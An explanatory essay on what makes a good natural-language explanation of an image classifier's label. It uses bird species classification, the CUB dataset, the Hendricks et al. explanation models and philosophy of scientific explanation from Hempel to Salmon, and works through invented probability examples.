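# What counts as a good explanation of a classifier's decision, as opposed to a description or a definition

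## Four questions about a labelled picture

A classifier assigns an input to one of a set of categories, called classes. A spam filter classifies emails. An image classifier takes a picture and returns the name of a class, usually with a score for each possible class. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled pictures. This learning produces millions of numbers rather than a written rule that a person could read, so a user who doubts a label has nothing to consult unless someone supplies a reason. Researchers have built systems that give a reason in an English sentence, but they disagree about what the sentence must do to count as an explanation.

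A classifier labels a photograph of a waterbird on a lake "western grebe". The bird has a black back, a long white neck, a yellow bill and a red eye. *Generating Visual Explanations*, by Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), uses this species to distinguish explanations from descriptions and definitions. The label is sensible, since All About Birds' *Western Grebe*, a species page from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, lists crisp black-and-white plumage, a yellow bill and a red eye. However, other birds share some of these features, which makes the label harder to explain.

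### Telling similar birds apart

Naming a bird's species is a case of fine-grained classification, the task of telling apart very similar classes. Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler (2026), in *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation*, attribute its difficulty to strong similarity between classes combined with variation within each class. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, asked InternVL3, a small open vision-language model (a model that relates images to text), multiple-choice questions about bird photographs. It chose correctly 99.76% of the time between broad groups such as birds and insects, 90.75% between genera, and 61.18% between species of one genus. These figures don't show how the strongest systems of late 2026 perform, but Yu and colleagues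 saw a similar decline in the other models they examined.

This matters for explanation as well as accuracy. Almost any true remark about the photograph, such as that the animal has feathers, supports "bird" over "insect", but very few support "western grebe" over another grebe.

Much of the research uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset, or CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 60 for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) took the list of species from an online field guide and gathered pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then filtered the pictures. For each remaining photograph, workers drew a box around the bird, marked the positions of 15 body parts and recorded which of 312 visual attributes they saw. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which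 has 15 choices.

Another team later added five sentences about each picture. According to *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), these mention neither the species nor the background. Hendricks and colleagues stress that nobody asked the writers why a bird belonged to its species. A system that learns from these sentences therefore learns from descriptions.

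Accuracy on CUB has risen a great deal. Wah and colleagues' baseline identified the species correctly in 10.3% of the full pictures. The network behind the 2016 grebe example reached 84%. Venkataramanan and colleagues list thirteen earlier systems with scores from 87.6% to 92.4% and report 92.8% for their own, which uses only the image when it classifies. Yu and colleagues cite a specialised system at 93.10%. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since certain pairs of species look nearly the same even to expert birdwatchers.

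The recent scores may also be slightly inflated. Caltech warns on the dataset's home page that CUB overlaps with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which many networks, including the one from Venkataramanan and colleagues, are first trained. *Assessing Representation Semantics* reports no exact overlap of images, only of bird categories, so the size of the effect is unclear. In any case, a system that is right 93 times in 100 may still output only names.

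### What each question asks for

Someone who looks at the photograph and its label can ask four different things about them.

A description, called a caption when it describes an image, answers the question "What does the picture show?" An example is "A large bird with a white neck and a black back, on water." Writing a caption requires only the picture, and anyone can check it by looking. It doesn't depend on the classifier's label, so this caption would be just as true if the classifier had output "Laysan albatross" (a large seabird).

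What is a western grebe? The answer is a definition, in the loose sense of a sentence about what members of a class are like in general. All About Birds' *Western Grebe Similar Species Comparison* provides the material for one: a large, slender grebe with a long neck, a sharp border between blackish upperparts and white neck, and a black cap that surrounds the eye. A person could write this without seeing the photograph. It can be accurate for the species but not for the bird in the picture, because the dark crown fades to greyish around the eye in winter.

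Why believe that this bird is a western grebe? The answer is a justification, which is evidence in the input that supports the label, whether or not the system used it. A justification requires the picture, the class and the alternatives, because the relevant evidence depends on them. If the alternative is Clark's grebe, a close relative, the observer should look at the cap, which on Clark's does not come down around the eye, and at the bill, which is a brighter yellow. If the alternative is a common loon, the loon's stockier body, shorter neck and much heavier bill are enough to tell the two apart, and the exact edge of the cap hardly matters. Sometimes the evidence is insufficient, and eBird, a birdwatching site, advises leaving unidentified some birds that look intermediate between western and Clark's grebes.

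The question "Why did the system output this label?" calls for a causal account, which states what in the input or the system produced the output. Some papers call this an introspective explanation. An investigator needs access to the system's inner workings or has to experiment on the system, for instance by covering the bird's eye in the photograph and running the classifier again, because looking at the bird alone doesn't reveal what produced the label.

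The cause may not be the plumage. Venkataramanan and colleagues compare attention maps, which show where a network's internal weighting falls, and find that an ordinary network puts more weight on the bird's surroundings than their own network does. This does not prove that the background decided the label, but it makes the possibility worth checking. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what really produced the output.

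| Question | Answer | What the answer needs as input | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the picture show? | Description | The image | The stated feature is not in the picture |
| What is a western grebe? | Definition | The class | Western grebes are not generally like that |
| Why believe this bird is one? | Justification | The image, the class and the alternatives | The bird lacks the feature, or the feature does not favour western grebe over the alternatives |
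| Why did the system output this label? | Causal account | Access to the system, or experiments on it | The stated cause played no part in producing the output |

A justification can be sound even when the label is wrong, because evidence can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, an unusual bird of another species may have the features that normally identify a western grebe. A causal account can also correctly explain a wrong label, and someone who is trying to fix the system will want that explanation.

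In conversation, people move from one kind of question to another without noticing. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of an imaginary system that sorts pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, by features such as the number of legs, eyes and wings. A user asks why a picture was labelled "spider" instead of "beetle". The system answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The user asks how it arrived at eight, and it highlights the legs it counted. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it refers to its training pictures, in which almost all the eight-legged animals were labelled "spider". The first question is about the evidence for the label, the second about the workings of the system, and the third about the origin of its definition.

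Miller's first answer, about the eight legs, is both a justification and a causal account, but only because Miller stipulates that the system classifies by features of this sort. A network trained on raw photographs may not use such features, so a red eye may be good evidence for the label and yet have no connection with what the network computed. Miller therefore distinguishes the two, saying that a justification shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system made it.

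### Two kinds of why-question

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel described a related ambiguity between two kinds of why-question in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). Someone who asks why the planets move in ellipses already accepts that they do and wants to know what accounts for it. Hempel called this an explanation-seeking question. But if a forecaster says that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and a listener asks "Why?", the listener has not yet accepted the claim and wants grounds for it. Hempel called this a reason-seeking, or epistemic, question, and thought "Why should it be believed that p?" was a clearer way to put it.

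The red eye in the photograph answers an epistemic question. It is a reason to believe that the bird is a western grebe, but it doesn't make the bird one, since a western grebe that lost both eyes would still be a western grebe. The bird's species depends on its biology. Ornithologists counted western and Clark's grebes as a single species until 1985, and separated them after learning that the two rarely interbreed, make different calls and differ substantially in their DNA, none of which is visible in a photograph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* similarly argues that a bird guide's account of how a species looks, however accurate, explains nothing of interest to biologists, and that it counts as mere description under the main theories of scientific explanation.

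Hempel thought that a good explanation of an event also gives grounds for believing that the event occurred, because it must show that the event was to be expected. Grounds for believing something, however, need not explain it. Measurements may strongly support the claim that the electrical resistance of metals rises with temperature without explaining why it rises. In his view, explaining the rise would require a general law or theoretical principle.

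The philosopher Michael Scriven disputed the claim that an explanation must give grounds for expecting what it explains. Only syphilis causes paresis, a paralysing disease, so he argued that an earlier syphilis infection explains why a patient has it. But few people with syphilis develop paresis, so the infection gave no reason to expect it. Hempel replied that the infection alone is therefore not an adequate explanation, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain winning a sweepstake. Their dispute doesn't affect the other half of Hempel's claim, which is the half that applies to the red eye.

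Classifiers add a complication because there are two facts to consider, that the bird is a western grebe and that the system output "western grebe". A justification gives grounds for believing the first, while a causal account explains the second. They therefore concern different facts as well as answering different kinds of "why", and Hempel's one-way connection does not hold between them. A complete causal account of the output would give grounds for believing that the system produced that label, which nobody doubted. It might give no grounds for believing that the bird is a grebe, for instance if the network had responded to the colour of the lake.

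The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that people speak of explaining the meaning of a word, and of explaining a decision when they intend to justify it. People also speak of explaining why an accident happened. Which answer deserves the word "explanation" therefore can't be settled by everyday usage, and has to be settled by what a person who asks about a label needs to be told.

### An example with invented numbers

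A small example with invented figures lets us compare the views on equal terms. Each figure is the share of birds of a species that show a feature, so 0.95 means 95 birds in 100.

| Feature (invented shares) | Western grebe | Laysan albatross | Horned grebe |
|---|---|---|---|
| White neck | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Red eye | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Long neck | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The numbers match real birds only loosely. The horned grebe, a smaller relative, has red eyes, but its neck is reddish in summer and whitish in winter, according to the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Horned Grebe* (2003), so the low figure for a white neck fits a summer bird. The example also omits Clark's grebe, which looks so much like the western grebe that these three features would do little to distinguish them. CUB includes similar figures for real birds. Its readme file, a copy of which is on GitHub, describes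 a table showing the percentage of the time that people think each of 312 attributes is present in each of 200 species. Unlike the invented figures, these percentages depend on what people notice as well as on what the birds are like.

### Five views

Hendricks and colleagues propose that an explanation of an image classifier's decision must be true of the particular image and must also point to the particular class. On a more permissive view, an accurate description or a sound definition is enough. On a contrastive view, the explanation must show why the image got this label rather than another one the questioner has in mind. Those who put faithfulness first accept only a report of what actually produced the output, however persuasive the evidence in the picture may be. On the remaining view, an explanation is good if it is useful to the person who gets it.

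## The view that an explanation must fit both the image and the class

Hendricks and colleagues require an explanation to have both image relevance and class relevance. Image relevance is the degree to which a sentence is true of the specific image, and class relevance is the degree to which it points to one class and not to the others. Their explanation of the western grebe label cites "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye". All three features are visible in the photograph, and the red eye helps rule out a Laysan albatross.

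On this view, an explanation must fit both the image and the class because someone who doubts the label needs to learn that the bird has certain features, and that birds with those features are usually western grebes. If either claim is false, the argument for the label fails. A caption that also fits an albatross doesn't support the second claim, and a definition may list features that the bird in the image lacks. For example, one of the 2016 systems wrote its sentences from the class name alone, and it attributed a red spot on the head to every downy woodpecker, including one whose photograph showed no red spot.

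Someone without access to the network can check whether an explanation fits both the image and the class. They can look at the picture to see whether the bird has a red eye, and use a field guide to find out how many species share that feature. The view can therefore be applied to any classifier, even one whose owner keeps its workings secret.

Hendricks and colleagues want the sentence to give a reasonable explanation of a label that the user already has, not to identify the species unaided. This is a sensible limit, given how closely Clark's grebe resembles the western grebe.

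### Justification for people who do not build classifiers

Hendricks and colleagues contrast their sentences with statements about the network itself, such as that a certain filter had a high activation. They chose to justify labels because a user who knows nothing about computer vision can do little with information about a filter. They credit this idea to a 2014 workshop paper by the computer scientists Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown, who developed it further in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017).

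Biran and McKeown start from the expert systems of the late twentieth century, which applied rules that people had written. A user who saw which rules had led to a conclusion could judge whether it was sound, so an account of the process was also a justification. Machine learning broke this connection, because even a complete account of a learned model means little to a doctor or an investor with no training in the field. Biran and McKeown therefore propose a short narrative "not about the model, but about the evidence that led to the prediction".

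Biran and McKeown calculate two numbers for each feature. A feature's effect is its weight for the predicted class multiplied by its value in the case being explained. Its importance is the same weight multiplied by the feature's average value among training examples of that class. In an invented example, a classifier gives "red eye" a weight of 2 for western grebe. The feature is 1 if the eye is visibly red and 0 otherwise, and it averages 0.9 among western grebes in the training data, so its importance is 1.8. In a photograph that shows the red eye, its effect is 2, and Biran and McKeown would call it normal evidence. If the bird's head is under its wing, the effect is 0, and they would report missing evidence.

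Importance roughly corresponds to class relevance, and effect to image relevance. However, Biran and McKeown take both numbers from the classifier's own weights, or from a simpler model that approximates them, so the evidence in their narrative contributed to the prediction. Hendricks and colleagues ask only that the evidence be compatible with the label. Their text generator receives the label and the classifier's internal summary of the image, but no information about which features decided the label. Their standard for justification is therefore easier to meet, and the success of Biran and McKeown's justifications in helping people judge predictions about share prices may not carry over to it.

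### Why class relevance belongs to the whole sentence

The invented figures for three species show why nobody can judge class relevance one word at a time. The calculation assumes that the three species are equally common and that the features are independent within each species, so having one feature doesn't change the chance of having another. The probability that a bird with a given feature is a western grebe is then the western grebe's share for that feature divided by the sum of the three species' shares. For "white neck" this is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.10) = 0.475. For two features together, the first step is to multiply the two shares within each species, which gives 0.855 for the western grebe, 0.019 for the albatross and 0.095 for the horned grebe.

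| Features in the sentence | Western grebe | Laysan albatross | Horned grebe |
|---|---|---|---|
| White neck | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| Red eye | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| White neck and red eye | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| White neck, red eye and long neck | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Given only "white neck", the western grebe is as likely as the albatross, and given only "red eye", the horned grebe is slightly more likely than the western grebe. Neither feature alone raises the western grebe's probability to one half, but together they raise it to 0.88, because the red eye excludes the albatross and the white neck excludes the horned grebe. Hendricks and colleagues make the same point with the bronzed cowbird. Many birds are black and several have red eyes, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird.

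The result depends on the assumptions. If albatrosses were ten times as common as western grebes in a collection of photographs, "white neck" would favour the albatross by ten to one. If two features nearly always occurred together, the second would add almost nothing, and multiplying would overstate the evidence. The calculation also assumes that the bird has the features in the sentence, so a false sentence about a red eye would produce the same 0.88.

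### How the 2016 system worked

The system Hendricks and colleagues built is now of historical interest, but its design turns each requirement into something a computer can optimise.

An image classifier takes the photograph and outputs a label and 8,192 numbers that summarise the image. A text generator receives both. It consists of two LSTMs, neural networks that process a sequence one item at a time, and it produces a probability for every possible next word. The system draws a word from these probabilities, feeds it back in, and repeats until it draws an end marker. It puts a fixed opening, such as "This is a western grebe because", before the generated text, so the word "because" does not show that the system has identified a reason.

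The label also enters the generator as a list of numbers. Hendricks and colleagues obtained this list by training a separate language model on the captions and averaging its internal state over the training sentences for each species. The list therefore summarizes how people usually describe that species. This can help when the picture is unclear, for instance when a patch of red might be an eye or an eyebrow and the species normally has red eyes.

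To obtain image relevance, they trained the generator to predict human-written captions word by word. The quantity to minimise, called the relevance loss, is

$$L_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{captions}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log p(w_k\mid w_{<k}, I, C)$$

The first sum runs over the $N$ captions in a training batch and the second over the $T$ words of each caption. $I$ is the image, $C$ is the class, $w_k$ is the word at position $k$ in the human caption and $w_{<k}$ are the words before it. If the generator gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the sum, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11. Minimising the loss therefore makes the human caption more probable.

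The paper's formula for this loss lacks the minus sign in both the preprint and the conference version. Minimising the formula as printed would drive the probability of every correct word towards zero. A generator trained that way could not have produced the readable sentences in the paper, so the error is almost certainly in the notation and not in the experiment.

Imitating captions does not make a sentence class relevant, because many captions would fit several species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward. They trained a second network, the sentence classifier, to guess the species from a caption without seeing the picture. During training, the generator produces a sentence $\tilde{w}$, and the reward is the probability that the sentence classifier assigns to the correct class, $R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C\mid\tilde{w})$. This is the quantity in the grebe table, except that the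 sentence classifier learns it from people's captions and not from counts of birds. The sentence is the only thing that the sentence classifier receives, so it has to contain enough information to identify the species. The complete training objective is to minimise

$$L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}\sim p(w\mid I,C)}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over sentences that the generator might produce, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts against imitation.

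Neural networks usually learn by gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the objective. Drawing a word is a discrete choice, so there is no gradient through it. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, avoids the problem. The average reward is the sum over all sentences of $p(\tilde{w})R_D(\tilde{w})$, and only $p$ depends on the generator's weights $W$. Since the gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$,

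$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W\log p(\tilde{w})\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average that the computer can estimate from sampled sentences. Training pushes up the probability of each sampled sentence in proportion to its reward. With the invented figures, the push would be 0.88 for a sentence with "white neck and red eye" and 0.475 for one with only "white neck". Because probabilities must add up to one, sentences with low rewards end up less probable.

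The sentence classifier was weak. It identified the species from unseen human captions only 22% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that the captions are partly responsible, since a sentence such as "This is a white bird with grey wings" describes many species.

### Five models compared

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Hendricks and colleagues compared five generators on CUB. The description model received only the image, and the definition model only the label. The other three were the full explanation model, a model trained without the reward ("explanation-label") and a model trained with the reward but never given the label ("explanation-discriminative"). In the conference version of the paper, they also trained a definition model with the reward.

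They measured image relevance by comparing each sentence with the human captions for the same photograph. METEOR counts matching words, including synonyms, and CIDEr counts matching phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. They measured class similarity by calculating CIDEr against all the captions for the species. They then calculated this score for each of the 200 species and recorded the correct one's position as the class rank, where 1 is the best possible result. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five sentences for each of 91 randomly chosen images by how well they explained the classification.

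| Model | Input | Reward in training | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank (lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Image and label | Yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |
| Definition | Label | No | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Explanation-label | Image and label | No | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
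| Description | Image | No | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Explanation-discriminative | Image | Yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Definition with reward | Label | Yes | 28.6 | 51.7 | 48.8 | 15.5 | Not ranked |

The explanation model came first on every measure. Adding the reward to a generator that already had the image and the label clearly improved the automatic scores, raising CIDEr from 44.7 to 56.7. Even so, the model's class rank was 13.12, which means that, on average, its sentences resembled the captions of about twelve other species more closely than those of the correct species.

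The scores for image relevance are harder to interpret. The definition model scored higher than the description model, even though only the description model received the photograph. With the reward, the definition model nearly matched the explanation-discriminative model (51.7 against 51.9). This is possible because people describe different birds of one species in similar words, so a model can score well by producing the typical caption for the species. METEOR and CIDEr measure how closely a sentence resembles the captions people wrote, so a sentence can score well even if it misdescribes the bird in the photograph.

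The bird watchers' judgments bear more directly on what makes a good explanation, but the margins are small. If the watchers had ranked the sentences at random, every model's expected average would have been 3.00. By a rough calculation, two models would typically have differed by about 0.23 over 91 rankings, or 0.17 if each watcher ranked all 91 images. The explanation model's lead of 0.14 over the definition model is smaller than either figure. Its lead of 0.33 over the description model is somewhat better evidence that these watchers wanted more than a caption.

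The preprint's text ranks the description model second, but its table ranks the definition model second. Hendricks and colleagues corrected the text in the conference version. The correction matters for their view because experts rated the definition model, which has no access to the image, almost as highly as the full system.

The three models that received the label all did better with the bird watchers than the two that did not. The explanation-discriminative model came last, despite its good CIDEr score. One possible reason is that it was trained to favour distinctive phrases but had to infer the species from the picture, so it may have produced phrases distinctive of the wrong species.

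A second test with people also gave a small difference. Hendricks and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk a sentence and two images, and asked them to choose the image that the sentence was about. They counted an image as correctly chosen if at least four of five workers picked it. Workers correctly chose 56% of the 200 images when the sentence was an explanation and 52% when it was a description, a difference of eight images.

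The explanation model's advantage was much larger on the sentence classifier, which identified the species from 59.13% of its sentences and 22.32% of the description model's. Hendricks and colleagues consider this measure unfair because they trained the explanation model to raise this score. The explanation model also receives the label, so it can learn stock phrases that the sentence classifier associates with a species, whether or not a birdwatcher would find them informative.

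*Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification*, a page about the system from the software toolkit XAITK, presents training on ordinary descriptions as an advantage because nobody has to pay experts to write explanations. Some captions do contain distinctive details. One describes a mostly black bird with some red and yellow in its wing, and the sentence classifier gave that caption a score of 0.99 for red-winged blackbird. But not everyone who described a bronzed cowbird mentioned its red eyes, and the reward can favour a distinctive feature only if enough caption writers noticed it. Hendricks and colleagues suggest field guides as an extra source, but note that matching a guide's vocabulary to that of the captions would be difficult.

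### When the typical feature is not in the picture

The two requirements can conflict because the reward $p(C\mid\tilde{w})$ depends on the sentence and the class but not on the image. If the grebe's eye is hidden, an accurate sentence that mentions only the "white neck" would get a reward of 0.475, while one that also mentions a red eye would get 0.88. Only the relevance loss discourages this addition, and only weakly, because many captions of other western grebes include the red eye.

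Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *Grounding Visual Explanations* that if a feature is common in a class, a generator may learn to cite it without using the image. There was already a hint of this in the earlier paper, where labelling a cliff swallow as a painted bunting led the model to mention colours that were not in the photograph.

The remedy was the phrase critic, a separate network that checks a sentence against the image. The 2016 generator first produces 100 candidate sentences for an image. A program extracts the phrases about features, such as "red beak" and "black face". Another network, trained on a large collection of everyday photographs to match phrases with regions, finds the best region for each phrase and scores the match. The critic combines the phrases, regions and scores into one number for the whole sentence. The system discards candidates to which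 the generator assigns too low a probability, which removes repetitions such as "a long neck, long neck, and red beak", and then selects the remaining candidate with the highest critic score.

The critic learned from pairs of sentences, one true of the image and one altered. Captions from other photographs made poor false examples, because they were often too obviously wrong or happened to be true of the image as well. The researchers instead changed details of true captions, for example turning "red head" into "black head". The training loss for a pair is

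$$\max(0,\; S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{true}} + 1)$$

where $S$ is the critic's score. The loss is zero once the true sentence scores at least one point higher than the altered one. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and training widens the gap. The critic's task is easier than the generator's because it doesn't have to produce fluent English.

The researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each phrase in the sentences generated for 2,000 images matched the picture, and accepted a judgment when at least two of three workers agreed. In their table, every phrase was correct in 52.10% of the sentences from the 2016 generator and in 61.97% of those that the critic selected. The paper's text gives 51.49% and 59.67%, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The critic improved the result by about eight to ten percentage points, depending on which figures are used.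 Almost half of the earlier system's sentences contained something false about the picture, so they were not good explanations by the standard of Hendricks and colleagues themselves.

The share of correct individual phrases rose only from 76.64% to 77.96%. Whole sentences improved much more, so either the errors must have become concentrated in fewer sentences or the selected sentences must have contained fewer phrases. The second would be less impressive, because sentences with fewer phrases have fewer chances to be wrong and usually contain less evidence for the species.

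The test did not measure class relevance. The critic's score measures only how well a sentence fits the picture, so the selected sentence is distinctive only to the extent that the 100 candidates already were. *Grounding Visual Explanations* gives the example of an eared grebe. The 2016 generator's sentence included "red eyes", which the paper calls the bird's most important property, but the critic gave a higher score to a sentence with "bright orange eyes". That sentence may match the colours in the photograph, but it is a worse guide to the species.

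The critic also missed some mistakes about the picture. It accepted "red beak" for a northern flicker with a black beak because the bird was holding a red fruit. Hendricks, Rohrbach and colleagues kept both requirements in *Generating visual explanations with natural language* (2021) and combined the generator and the critic into one system.

### What replaced these systems

Large vision-language models now write such sentences, and researchers train them with rewards that resemble parts of the 2016 design. *CapRL* (2025) rewards a caption if a language model can answer multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. As in 2016, the text must contain the necessary information, but the questions concern matters such as the colour of a frisbee, so the reward favours a thorough description over one that singles out a class. *CCCaption* (2026) separately rewards completeness,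 the share of facts in the image that the caption covers, and correctness, the share of the caption's claims that the image supports. The correctness reward serves the same purpose as the phrase critic, but neither reward measures class relevance. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) lists another reward now in use, which favours captions that let a search system find the original image. This reward favours distinctive details, but they may distinguish the photograph rather than the species.

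Other researchers changed the order so that the system writes the text before it chooses the label. The system in *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2025) writes an explanation and then predicts the class from it, although the final classifier also receives features of the image. *DeepTaxon* (2026) first retrieves several candidate species with example photographs. A vision-language model then compares the new photograph with each candidate in writing, and either chooses one or reports that none matches well enough.

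*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) removes the image from the final step. A small vision-language model, prompted to describe visible attributes, writes five captions for each photograph. A program replaces any species or group names with a neutral term such as "the object", and a text classifier predicts the species from the edited captions. It is right 76.92% of the time on CUB, compared with 22% for the sentence classifier of 2016. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the newer classifier is stronger and combines five captions that a machine wrote for this purpose. They do show that a written description can now contain most of the information needed to name a bird. The best image classifiers are still about 16 percentage points more accurate.

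A further experiment by Cagliyan and colleagues shows that fitting the class can still conflict with fitting the image. They took test images from the 20 species that their system most often got wrong, and inserted into each caption the phrase most typical of the correct species. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. They reasonably present this as evidence that people can correct the system by editing its text. But the text classifier cannot check whether the inserted phrase is true of the photograph, so a false phrase can also raise the score.

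Recent models also fail each requirement separately. Shi, Li and colleagues' *Enhancing Cognition and Explainability of Multimodal Foundation Models with Self-Synthesized Data* gives the example of a model that identified a bird as a seagull because it was flying over the ocean, as many seabirds do. In Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues' *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a system correctly labelled a cerulean warbler but supported the label with a white belly and a grey head, which the researchers classed as an incorrect explanation.

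Image relevance depends on reading the features correctly, which remains difficult for some models. Yu and colleagues asked InternVL3, the small open model from their species test, about the attributes of birds in CUB. It was right 85% of the time for eye colour, but only 51% for bill colour, 29% for the colour of the upperparts and 10% for tail shape. Some of these errors may reflect mistakes by the workers who recorded the attributes. Most of the 312 attributes are absent from any one photograph, so a model that always answered "no" would score well. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) therefore asks about one feature at a time, such as wing colour, and offers wrong answers that are real traits of other birds.

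## The view that a description or a definition is enough

Hendricks and colleagues do not count a sentence as an explanation if it fits only the image or only the class. A more permissive view accepts an accurate description or a sound definition as an explanation. Philosophers of science gave this view some support when they proposed that explaining something means deriving it from a general statement and the facts of the case. Engineers also supported it by building classifiers that check a picture against a list of described features, so the user can read the list the system used to decide.

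### Deriving a label from a general statement

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the covering-law model, in which an explanation is an argument whose conclusion states the fact to be explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conclusion must follow logically from true premises, and one of those premises must be a law of nature without which the conclusion would not follow. For example, Newton's laws, together with the masses, positions and velocities of Mars and the sun, entail where Mars will be on a later date.

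A bird label can take the same form:

1. Every bird with a long white neck, a red eye and a black cap that surrounds the eye is a western grebe.
2. This bird has a long white neck, a red eye and a black cap that surrounds the eye.
3. Therefore, this bird is a western grebe.

In a covering-law explanation of a classifier's decision, a definition supplies the general rule and a description supplies the facts about the input. Neither entails the label on its own, so the covering-law model supports only a version of the view that requires both.

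Most definitions also only say what features the members of a class have, which isn't enough to show that something belongs to the class. "Western grebes have red eyes" doesn't imply that a bird with a red eye is a western grebe, because horned grebes have red eyes too. The argument needs a premise that birds with these features are western grebes.

The caption "This is a western grebe because it has a long white neck" might be defended as a shortened argument that leaves the listener to supply the definition. Hempel defended a similar idea against Scriven, who had pointed out that a person can explain a spill by saying that a knee hit the desk and caused the inkwell to tip over, without mentioning any law. Hempel answered that anyone who says "caused" tacitly claims that some law connects the two events. But if the caption is a shortened argument, it succeeds only if the unstated generalisation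 is true, and this one is false, because swans also have long white necks.

Real generalisations about plumage have exceptions. The western grebe's cap, for example, fades around the eye in winter. Hempel allowed for exceptions with a statistical version of the model, in which the premises must make the conclusion highly probable. In the invented three-species example, a white neck alone gives the western grebe a probability of 0.475, which is too low, while a white neck, red eye and long neck together give 0.97.

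The general statement must also be more than an accidental truth. Hempel's example was that every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, which, even if true, does not explain why any one member is bald. A dataset can easily produce such accidents. If a collection of photographs happened to contain no Clark's grebes, every large, long-necked, black-and-white grebe in it might be a western grebe. That generalization would become false once someone added a photograph of a Clark's grebe.

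### The flagpole and the grebe's eye

A derivation can meet all of these conditions and still not explain anything. Given the laws of light, the height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun entail the length of the pole's shadow, and they explain it. The same laws let us derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this is because the pole causes the shadow, not the other way around.

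The grebe argument infers the bird's species from its red eye, which is evidence of the species and not a cause of it, much as one might infer a pole's height from its shadow. The argument can run from cause to effect if it explains the system's output instead, since the picture comes before the output. But its general premise must then be about the system, for instance that it outputs "western grebe" for every picture with these features, and no field guide contains that premise.

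People also explain features by class, as in "It has red eyes because it is a grebe." Prasada and Dillingham (2006) report six experiments on such explanations in *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception*. They found evidence that people attribute some properties, such as a dog's four legs, to the kind of thing it is, but not others, such as being brown. They call the first kind of link a principled connection and distinguish it from a strong but merely statistical one. For example, barns are typically red, but people find it less natural to say that something is red because it is a barn.

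Young children already make this distinction. In *The development of principled connections and kind representations*, Haward, Wagner and colleagues (2018) asked 76 children aged four to seven and 36 adults whether something is wrong with a thing that lacks a typical property. At every age, people expected principled properties, such as barking in dogs, more than statistical ones, such as wearing a collar. In another experiment, children and adults were more likely to explain a property by naming the kind when the property was principled.

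This habit may be one reason a definition can feel like an explanation of a label. But "because it is a grebe" assumes the class, which is what someone who doubts the label wants supported. The properties that a kind explains well can be poor evidence for it. Having four legs has a principled connection to being a dog, but it doesn't help distinguish a dog from a cat. A collar makes "dog" much more likely than "fox", even though its connection to dogs is only statistical.

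A listener's satisfaction doesn't show that an answer is a good explanation either. *Tautological formal explanations* reports that some researchers regard answers such as "because it is a bird" as near tautologies that add no information, but people often find them more satisfying than explicit tautologies.

### True premises that explain nothing

Another well-known objection is that a conclusion can follow from irrelevant premises. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Similarly, all table salt that a witch has touched with her wand dissolves in water, but the wand does not explain why.

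The grebe argument can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone adds "and that swam past a camera on a Tuesday" to line 1, and this is true of the bird in the picture. The premises are still true and the conclusion still follows, but the day explains nothing. Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

Salmon's remedy was to include a factor in an explanation only if it changes the probability of the outcome. In the three-species example, each species starts with a probability of one third. Learning that the bird has feathers, or that the day was Tuesday, leaves the probability of western grebe at one third, so neither fact belongs in the explanation. Learning that the bird has a red eye raises the probability to 0.48. This test therefore removes many true but useless sentences from captions.

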